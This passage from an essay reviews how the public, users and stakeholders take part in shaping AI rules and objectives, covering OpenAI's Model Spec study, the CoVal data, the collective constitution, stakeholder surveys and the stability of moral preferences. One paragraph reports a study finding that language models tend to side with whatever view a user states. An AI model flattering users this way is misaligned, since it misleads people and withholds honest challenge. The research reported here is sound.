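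The 80% figure would be the same whether everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or a fifth of the people disagreed with all of them, so it doesn't show that four in five people accept the rules. OpenAI also notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore be between participants and earlier raters.

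To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI had researchers read people's explanations and had a model draft and test new wording. Staff then reviewed the proposals. The AI vendor OwnYourAI summarised what happened to three of them in *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025).

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever politician or party it concerns | Adopted | Clarified the existing rule |
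| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted better safeguards first |

The decision on tailored content shows a limit of judging cases one at a time. A participant might see nothing wrong with a single leaflet written for young farmers, and it may be harmless. But OpenAI had to consider a rule that would let anyone generate a different message for every voter in a country. If participants had thought about that, they might have changed their minds, which would mean the disagreement was mostly about facts. Or they might have put freedom of political speech first. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to them, so nobody knows how they would have responded.

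A company can reasonably refuse a popular change for safety reasons, but OpenAI selected the requests, interpreted the answers and decided which objections to accept. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules at the top of its hierarchy. The participants had some influence over the wording, mostly where OpenAI already agreed with them.

### Recording reasons as well as choices

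In January 2026, OpenAI released more of the study's data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report that participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. The cleaned data contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

The researchers released two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per request that one answer could satisfy. One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold the manager. The core version leaves out both criteria, so it doesn't settle whether the model should condemn the manager. Under its criteria,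 the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only job adverts.

In another example, a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted only the advantages, with no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the model to explain the Islamic context or point out the drawbacks for women. The core version requires the model to mention gender equality and drops both the religious context and the request to leave out commentary. Its four criteria are compatible with one another, but they still favor one side of the dispute.

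Hitzig and colleagues checked both versions against new rankings by 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Each version predicted an individual's preference between two answers a little over 60% of the time. The full version ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, and the core version 76%, so removing the conflicts did not reduce accuracy by this measure. The researchers' decision to publish both versions is valuable because a developer who judged them only by how well they predict the crowd would have no reason to keep the disagreements.

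The full version is still an incomplete record of conflict. Participants never saw each other's criteria, so they couldn't object to them as Polis users can by voting. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts only twice as much as one with the same average rating that only its author rated.

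Public input remains advisory at OpenAI. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes to the spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) adapt a ladder of citizen participation to AI and place this kind of arrangement on the second of four rungs, where a company takes limited feedback but controls the process.

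### Diaries of misaligned answers

Some researchers have instead worked with small groups of people who use a model for the same purpose. For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 people who used language models for research kept a diary for two weeks before a three-hour workshop. Whenever an answer didn't fit the situation, they noted what they had asked, what was wrong with the reply, what they did about it and whether that worked.

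In the workshops, participants described what had happened, then why it mattered, and then the value at stake. The researchers gave them a definition of a value but no list to choose from, which reduces the risk that people just repeat the interviewer's terms. One participant had asked the model how to handle distress among people taking part in a study. According to the model's response, leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis would make the research less true to lived experience. The participant's group then set itself the goal of working carefully and responsibly with vulnerable people. A general instruction to be "helpful" would probably not have brought up this concern.

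Participants named values such as research integrity, reliability, human care and sustainability, but only one group explicitly identified a trade-off, between reliability and sustainability. This may be due more to the method than to the participants, because Arzberger and colleagues recruited through their own academic networks, grouped people from similar disciplines, and asked each group to settle on one problem to solve. Groups that mixed disciplines might have disagreed more about what counts as good evidence.

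Participants also proposed ways to act on their values, including sliders for balancing one value against another and a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on. Some wanted to stop using the model when it didn't suit the task, which Arzberger and colleagues treat as a legitimate choice. A company that learns only from the ratings of people who keep using its model would not hear from those who stop.

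### Editors writing a standard for a model

Enni and colleagues worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a chatbot to present its articles. Editors normally check each article before publication, but they can't check answers that a model writes on demand. The researchers wanted the editors to write down a standard for the model to follow.

In the first workshop, in late 2025, four senior editors worried that the chatbot would repeat outdated articles. They also thought its formal tone, copied from the articles, was wrong for its mostly young and non-academic readers. The editors knew what tone they wanted but couldn't turn it into instructions. For the second workshop, in spring 2026, the researchers therefore had editors mark up and rewrite the chatbot's answers, first alone and then together, to work out the principles behind their corrections. The resulting standard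 is meant to change as editors find new problems.

This approach suits knowledge that people use without being able to state it. An editor may recognise a misleading summary at once but need several examples to explain why. Editors also have to answer for what the encyclopedia publishes, which gives them a better claim to set its rules than a random sample of the public. But the readers whose needs prompted the discussion of tone weren't there, and students might have asked for things that editors dislike. The project had also decided, before either workshop, that the chatbot should rely only on the encyclopedia's articles and decline questions the articles don't cover, so the standard governs only how the chatbot answers.

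### The case for seeking agreement

Both companies looked mainly for rules that most people could accept. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers a reason to do so. He argues that a rule is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion, where people are moved by good arguments rather than threats or status. John Rawls thought that citizens of a free society would never agree about religion or the meaning of life, but could support the same basic political principles for different reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. For example, a Quaker and an atheist could agree, without settling their other differences, that a model should refuse to help build a bomb.

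A high score on Polis resembles an overlapping consensus, since groups that usually disagree support the same statement. It doesn't meet Habermas's standard, because participants in the constitution project voted on statements without discussing them. Huang and colleagues list discussion among participants as a future improvement. A vote also doesn't show whether people had reasons they could defend to others.

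*What are human values* (2024) describes a method that comes somewhat closer. Participants state the values they would want to guide the model in a particular situation, then judge which of two values is wiser there. The results form a network called a moral graph. In one case, values from women who had sought advice about abortion rose towards the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts. Eighty-nine percent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That is encouraging, but the participants already accept that one value can be wiser than another, and some of the deepest disagreements are about whether that is true.

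### The case for keeping conflict visible

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects the search for a rational consensus. She argues that every agreement excludes somebody and partly reflects who has power at the time, so presenting it as what reasonable people think hides the exclusion. In her "agonistic" view of democracy, institutions should try to turn enemies into adversaries rather than end conflict. Adversaries oppose each other's ideas but accept each other's right to fight for them.

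Her argument applies well to the dropped statements about liberty and the common good. Selecting the rules with the most agreement gave Anthropic a constitution it could use, but only people who read the accompanying report or data would learn that Americans were divided on a basic question about the model's priorities.

A model has to give some answer, and an unresolved dispute doesn't determine which. Mouffe's view is more useful for deciding what to record and who may reopen a decision than for choosing a rule. It is also closer to Rawls's than it first appears. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) counts Rawls's later work among the traditions that hold that genuine value conflict should remain visible in public debate.

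### Publishing dissent or allowing several behaviours

The simplest compromise is to adopt a rule and publish the disagreement next to it, as courts do with dissenting opinions. A constitution could list, beside each principle, its level of support in each opinion group and the best-supported statement against it. This would take little work, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already released much of the data. The model would behave the same way for the people who lost, but they would know that they lost and could cite the published disagreement when the company revises the rule.

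A more ambitious option is to let models behave in more than one way. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe three versions that researchers have proposed. Applied to a question such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, they would work as follows:

- An Overton model covers the range of reasonable views.
- A steerable model answers from the viewpoint that a user or community has chosen.
- A distributional model gives each view about as often as people in a population hold it.

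If 60% of people think eating meat is acceptable, a distributional model would tell roughly six users in ten that it is. The answers would be balanced overall, but each user would see only one. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that models tend to agree with whatever view the user has expressed, so a model could give diverse answers across its users without challenging any of them. They want models to say when a question is contested, and to change position when the user gives a reason but not merely because the user is annoyed. In their small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models tended to follow the user and did poorly at changing position for good reasons. Someone has to judge which reasons are good, and the researchers admit that this judgement is also open to dispute.

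OpenAI's Model Spec already allows some variation by separating hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which users and developers can change. The 2025 study also mentions that there could be several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values. Having several sets would work well for disagreements about tone, such as whether a model should scold a manager who asks a sexist question.

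As with social media feeds, individual settings would not settle disputes about effects on other people. Voters who receive tailored political messages don't choose the sender's settings, so the company or a legislature still has to set one rule for everybody.

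## When participation fails to reveal a conflict

People who reviewed rules for language models could influence at least the wording of a document that guides the models. In many commercial projects, people outside the company first see an AI system after somebody has chosen its objective. They can report a confusing button but have little chance to dispute what the system maximises.

### When companies ask, and whom

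For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), Kallina, Bohné and Singh surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. None of the ten described setting a system's objective with its intended users or other people it affects. Nearly all said that their own managers, or a client's, had given them the objective. Three had asked outsiders whether the objective was worth pursuing. Eight said that most outside involvement came late, when there was something to show people.

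In the survey, the most common ways of involving outsiders were testing a prototype (42%) and usability testing (41%). Suppose a company invites moderators to try a nearly finished comment filter. If they can't find the button that restores a comment, the company can move it in an afternoon. But the company may have to relabel its data and retrain the model if they notice that the filter removes a reclaimed word, so it has a reason to postpone that fix until the next version.

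Many people affected by AI systems are never involved in developing them. In a survey by Kallina and colleagues, 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. For affected people who don't use the system, the figures were 32% and 11%. Teams were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, though that test is weak because only about five respondents had involved the public at all.

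Eight of the ten interviewees thought that what stakeholders said might conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven thought it might conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared mainly about bad press. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

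A sample of ten people is too small to show how common this is. The participants agreed to join a study of stakeholder involvement, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most practitioners are. Other companies may therefore involve outsiders even less, but people who care about the subject may also judge their employers more harshly.

Research projects have a similar problem, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation. For *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 people who had written them. Several interviewees from the public sector said that legislation already required a risk assessment tool, so stakeholders could discuss how to use it but not whether to. Project leaders usually decided who counted as a stakeholder, what role each person had and whether the group had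 to reach a consensus. Kallina and colleagues cite a later review of 80 research articles, which found that most projects involved stakeholders without letting them influence the core objectives.

Researchers also had practical reasons for limiting participation. One interviewee called the ideal of full participation "an absurd argument", because someone who took part in every decision would have no time for their own life. Some projects used stand-ins instead, including one in which researchers designing educational AI asked teachers to think like children.

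The interviewee is right that nobody can take part in everything, but a team with only a few hours of people's time can choose when to use it. An hour of participation before anyone picks the target variable would probably reveal more about values than several hours of usability testing.

### Participation that lends legitimacy

A company can consult people after making the important decisions and then present the result as something the community helped design. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation washing". They compare it with urban planning, where some cities require workshops with residents before approving a project. These workshops can become a performance in which experts ignore what residents say.

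Involving people without letting them make the rules is a much older practice than AI. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how British colonial governments in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs. The chiefs' involvement made the system look legitimate, but the colonial government still made the rules.

Both papers want better participation, not less of it. Sloane and colleagues set three conditions:

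- Companies should treat participation as work, which means asking for consent, offering a way to opt out and paying people. This includes users whose clicks improve a model.
- Short consultations should be designed for one particular context, with room for marginalised groups to help shape the system.
- Projects that claim to pursue justice should share knowledge openly and last long enough to deal with the causes of harm.

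Birhane and colleagues offer 17 questions for people planning a project. Several are relevant to hidden conflicts, such as whether participants can question the system's existence, how the process allows for disagreement, and whether the team could collect its data again if participants objected to it.

A community has more power when it controls something the developers need. In 2018, Māori people in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They refused to share the data with outside companies and insisted that any technology built with it must primarily benefit Māori. Their refusal exposed a conflict with advocates of open data, who want anyone to be free to reuse such recordings. A project that measured success by downloads would have counted the refusal only as a loss. Few people whom companies consult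 can refuse so effectively, because the company usually already has the data.

A company can use a consultation for publicity and still learn about a real conflict from it. Amsterdam's Participation Council failed to stop Smart Check, but it put its objections in writing, so journalists could later report them. A conflict stays hidden when a company announces that 500 people took part but doesn't publish their objections.

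### How intermediaries lose objections

Somebody has to turn what participants say into a form that a model can use. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who do this, whom they call "participation brokers". Brokers decide whom to invite, run the sessions and convert the results into labels, datasets or requirements. Some reported that participants became frustrated when conversations narrowed from the participants' problems to the data formats a classification model needed. One broker said it was difficult to get participants to "express their concerns and needs correctly".

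In a hypothetical example of what can go missing, a broker discusses comments with members of a forum and has a form with a single field for marking each comment "abusive" or "not abusive".

| What a member says | What the broker enters | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| That word is fine among us, but not from a stranger | Not abusive | The meaning depends on who is speaking |
| It's abusive, but I'd rather answer it than have it removed | Abusive | The member opposes removal |
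| You shouldn't be scoring our private group at all | Nothing | The member opposes the system |

The broker could preserve the point about strangers by adding a field for who wrote the comment, and the point about removal by asking separately what the forum should do. No extra field would address the objection to scoring a private group. The broker has to take that objection to whoever can cancel the project, but a broker employed to produce labels may not know who that is or may not want to ask.

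Brokers can also narrow the discussion before it starts. Some began by showing participants a working model, because few could picture what machine learning might do for them. This helps, but Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that starting with the model may rule out the option of not using machine learning.

Some brokers let participants report whether the data reflected their interests and not only the model's requirements. This is a sensible check because participants know best what they meant. It would be even more useful if the brokers also recorded comments that did not fit any field.

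The interviews show how objections get lost but not how often. Cooper and Zafiroglu spoke to brokers, not participants, and looked for projects that other researchers regarded as successful. Less careful projects may lose more objections. An objection that reaches the data can still disappear when developers combine the answers. For example, Anthropic's public constitution included only widely supported statements, which left out the opposing ones about liberty and the common good.

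### Whether people give the same answer twice

In most of the methods described so far, researchers ask each person a question once. If people would answer differently a week later, researchers could mistake a passing mood for a difference in values. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers change over time, using choices about who should receive a kidney.

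Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session they saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The researchers ran the experiment twice and analysed only people who had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second.

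They measured how consistently each person answered a repeated question:

Stability = times the person gave their more common answer ÷ times they answered

Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten would score 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%. The table gives the results of the second study, in which each repeated pair appeared twice per session.

| Repeated pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
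|---|---|---|
| Three pairs with an obvious answer | Over 99% | Over 99%, on average |
| Divisive pair 1 | 63% | 86% |
| Divisive pair 2 | 53% | 86% |
| Divisive pair 3 | 72% | 88% |

When the choice was hard, people departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent across all six pairs. The measure also slightly overstates consistency, because the researchers identified each person's usual choice from the same answers. For example, someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% for consistency on average.

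These figures matter for anyone looking for conflicts between people. Suppose two people have the same priorities, and each chooses patient A 86% of the time. If a researcher asks each of them once, the probability that they disagree is:

2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24

So they would appear to disagree about a quarter of the time although they have the same priorities.

Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, predictions from models of the same person in different sessions agreed 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of different people. This suggests that a person's preferences in one session are only slightly more similar to their own in another session than to other people's.

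Part of the disagreement comes from the models themselves. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, and models of those people still agreed only 89% of the time. Real people's agreement with themselves was about 9 percentage points below that benchmark, and their agreement with others was about 15 points below it. People therefore do differ from one another, but the variation within one person is more than half as large as the variation between people.

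Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the unstable answers. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). Answers were less stable when the two patients had similar scores according to a person's own estimated weights. Some of these people may have been indifferent, in which case choosing a different patient each time wouldn't mean they had changed their minds. The researchers point out that the patients would still care which of them was chosen.

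A survey can't avoid the problem by leaving out close calls between patients, because researchers need those answers to learn how people weigh waiting time against years of life. If one patient is better in every respect, nearly everybody chooses that patient, however they weigh the two.

Random wavering tends to cancel out when researchers average many people's answers, so a large survey may still produce a reliable average. Wavering is more damaging when a system models each person separately. Delgado and colleagues describe a project in which a model of a participant's preferences would keep voting on that person's behalf for an unspecified time, even if those preferences changed.

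Changes in a person's answers can reveal a conflict between their own values. Someone who chooses the long-waiting patient on Monday, and on Thursday chooses the patient who would gain more years of life, may care about both considerations but be unable to satisfy both. Researchers could repeat the hardest questions on another day and call a disagreement a group conflict only if it persists.

This evidence comes from small samples, mostly of Americans, none of whom had to live with the consequences. Kidney patients and doctors might waver more or less than these participants did.

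### Whether a method reveals a conflict or produces it

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans as they made such choices. Participants imagined serving on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. They said which facts about patients should count, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their reasons. Two of the pairs had produced unstable answers in the earlier experiment. Participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

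Four people changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while explaining their view. One first said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant should be irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision. Keswani and colleagues describe this as preference construction, in which people form a preference while answering a question instead of reporting one they already had.

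If the interview helped to create the preference, it may also have helped to create any conflict with other people's preferences. How much this matters depends on what the researchers claim to have found. One kidney can't go to both the patient who has waited longest and the patient who would live longest with it, whatever anyone says in an interview. But a claim that patients prioritize waiting time and doctors prioritize survival depends on their answers, which might have been different if the question had been different.

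Researchers can test such a claim by asking in more than one way. The 412 Food Rescue employee chose one set of priorities when comparing recipients and another when writing rules. If two people had given those answers, they would have seemed to have a value conflict. If a difference between groups appears in both formats, and again after people have had time to think, the format probably didn't create it. People may change their answers in a group discussion because they heard a good argument or because they didn't want to argue with a senior colleague, so researchers should ask them again in private.

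A preference that somebody forms during an interview can be as genuine as one they already held. Most people have never had to decide whether a stranger's children should affect who gets a kidney, so they have no earlier opinion to report. A view they reach after an hour of thought is probably a better guide to what they value than a quick first answer.

A formula can also attribute to people preferences they reject. One interviewee thought it mattered whether a patient had dependants but refused to weigh two children against one. A standard points system gives a patient more points for each dependant, so it would favour a parent of two over a parent of one. Half the interviewees used cut-offs or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent.

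People can also appear to agree when their values conflict. Most interviewees thought that time on the waiting list should count, but for different reasons. Some saw it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and some thought it only fair to serve people in order. Three people with these reasons could give waiting time the same weight and then disagree about a patient who has waited eight years but remains in fairly good health. A follow-up question would reveal this conflict, which can't be seen from the weights alone.

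### Whether a panel has the authority to decide

Even when a panel has found a real conflict and its members have settled views about it, the panel may not be the right body to resolve it. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes demands for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI, and argues that those demands rest on weak grounds. As *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* summarises this position, existing political institutions should make these decisions. Voters can remove a legislature that makes bad rules about welfare algorithms, but not an advisory panel of 15 volunteers.

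Some supporters of participation accept part of this argument. Birhane and colleagues say that activities organised by private companies can't substitute for democratic politics, because citizens have a right to hold decision-makers to account. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to the vocabulary, arguing that democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy. One of its examples is Lee and colleagues' work, in which stakeholders' models voted on food donations. The objection is fair, particularly because the people who ate the food had no model in the vote.

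*Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues that people who rely on elected institutions to control AI from outside underestimate how much AI influences democratic processes. For example, voters may form their opinions of a bill to regulate social media from posts that a platform's ranking algorithm selected for them.

Legislatures also rarely discuss choices as specific as a target variable. No parliament voted on how many likes a reply should be worth, and an Amsterdam councillor learned of Smart Check only when its pilot was about to begin. When such choices are left to elected bodies, engineers often end up making them, at least until something goes wrong.

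Himmelreich's position is more convincing about who should make a decision than about who should inform it. A panel needs some form of public authority to decide whether every welfare applicant should get a risk score, but it can report that applicants object to the scoring without such authority, just as a journalist can. This supports the compromise suggested earlier for screening systems, in which a panel raises objections and elected representatives decide.

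This division of work is harder to apply to a private company, because no elected body normally approves the objective of a social media feed. A legislature could require the company to publish what its users and other affected people objected to, and how it responded. Kallina and colleagues similarly suggest requiring developers to complete an impact assessment at the start of a project, explaining how they chose the objective and what part affected communities played. Their survey gives some reason to think this could work. Only 28% of respondents cited legal requirements as a reason for involving stakeholders, but those who did ranked them among their most important reasons.

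### Systems with too many uses to consult about

A panel can discuss a welfare algorithm because its members know what the system is for. But one general-purpose language model may summarise medical notes, write school reports and help with divorce papers, and its developer may not know about most of these uses. Kallina and colleagues suggest future research on how to involve stakeholders when a model's uses are unclear.

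Larger panels help less than one might expect. Suppose a model has a billion users, and one in a thousand of them depends on it because of a particular disability. That is a million people. A random panel of 1,000 users would include one of them on average, and would include none at all with probability:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Only a developer who already knows that the group has a distinct interest can deliberately recruit more of its members, but participation is supposed to find conflicts that the developer has not thought of. The calculation also leaves out people who never use the model, such as a tenant whose landlord uses it to write eviction letters.

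Sloane and colleagues see a more basic conflict between participation and scale. Companies profit when a product spreads to new settings at little extra cost, while useful participation depends on the details of one setting. A company might consult nurses while it develops a model and then sell the model to schools, where the nurses' advice is of little use. They conclude that a company needs to budget for more participation as it expands into new settings.

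One practical approach is for organisations that use the model to consult the people affected. A hospital can ask its patients whether the model should summarise their notes, and can limit or refuse that use. It can't change what the developer trained the model to prefer, so patients' objections to the model itself would have to reach the developer. A hospital has little reason to pass them on unless the developer asks, and a developer with thousands of customers would receive many differently worded versions of the same complaint. Somebody would have to sort them, which raises the same problem as the broker's form.

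### Comparisons with ordinary design

The best test of participation would have two teams design the same system, one with stakeholders and one without, and compare the conflicts they found. None of the projects described so far did this, though a few made narrower comparisons.

| Project | What the researchers compared | What the comparison leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Models trained on a public and a company-written constitution | Whether the public process found conflicts that staff had missed |
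| Wikibench | Labels from discussion and labels from single volunteers | Whether the filter would treat newcomers differently |
| WeBuildAI | An algorithm's choices and dispatchers' past choices | Whether the gains came from participation or from using a computer |

The constitution project comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the models it compared differed only in their constitutions. Its results are some evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. They don't show that participation is a good way to find conflicts, which the project was not designed to test.

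Birhane and colleagues warn that many benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure, so a simple cost-benefit analysis can make participation look wasteful. This is a good reason not to judge it only by a model's accuracy. Hidden conflicts are easier to count than these benefits. Independent reviewers could read both teams' reports without knowing which team had consulted anyone, and check each reported conflict against the three conditions given at the start.

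For a fair comparison, the team without stakeholders should also carry out a careful audit. Obermeyer and colleagues found the conflict over medical costs by analysing records, and Aaron Halfaker knew about the tension over editors' past warnings before anyone interviewed him. If an audit finds most of the same conflicts for less money, a developer could reserve participation for conflicts that don't appear in records, such as the Participation Council's objection to scoring every applicant.

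Published cases probably make participation look more productive than it is, because researchers have more to write about when they find something. Sloane and colleagues propose a shared database of projects in which participation failed. The database would be more informative if it also included projects where people were consulted early, had real influence and raised no conflict.
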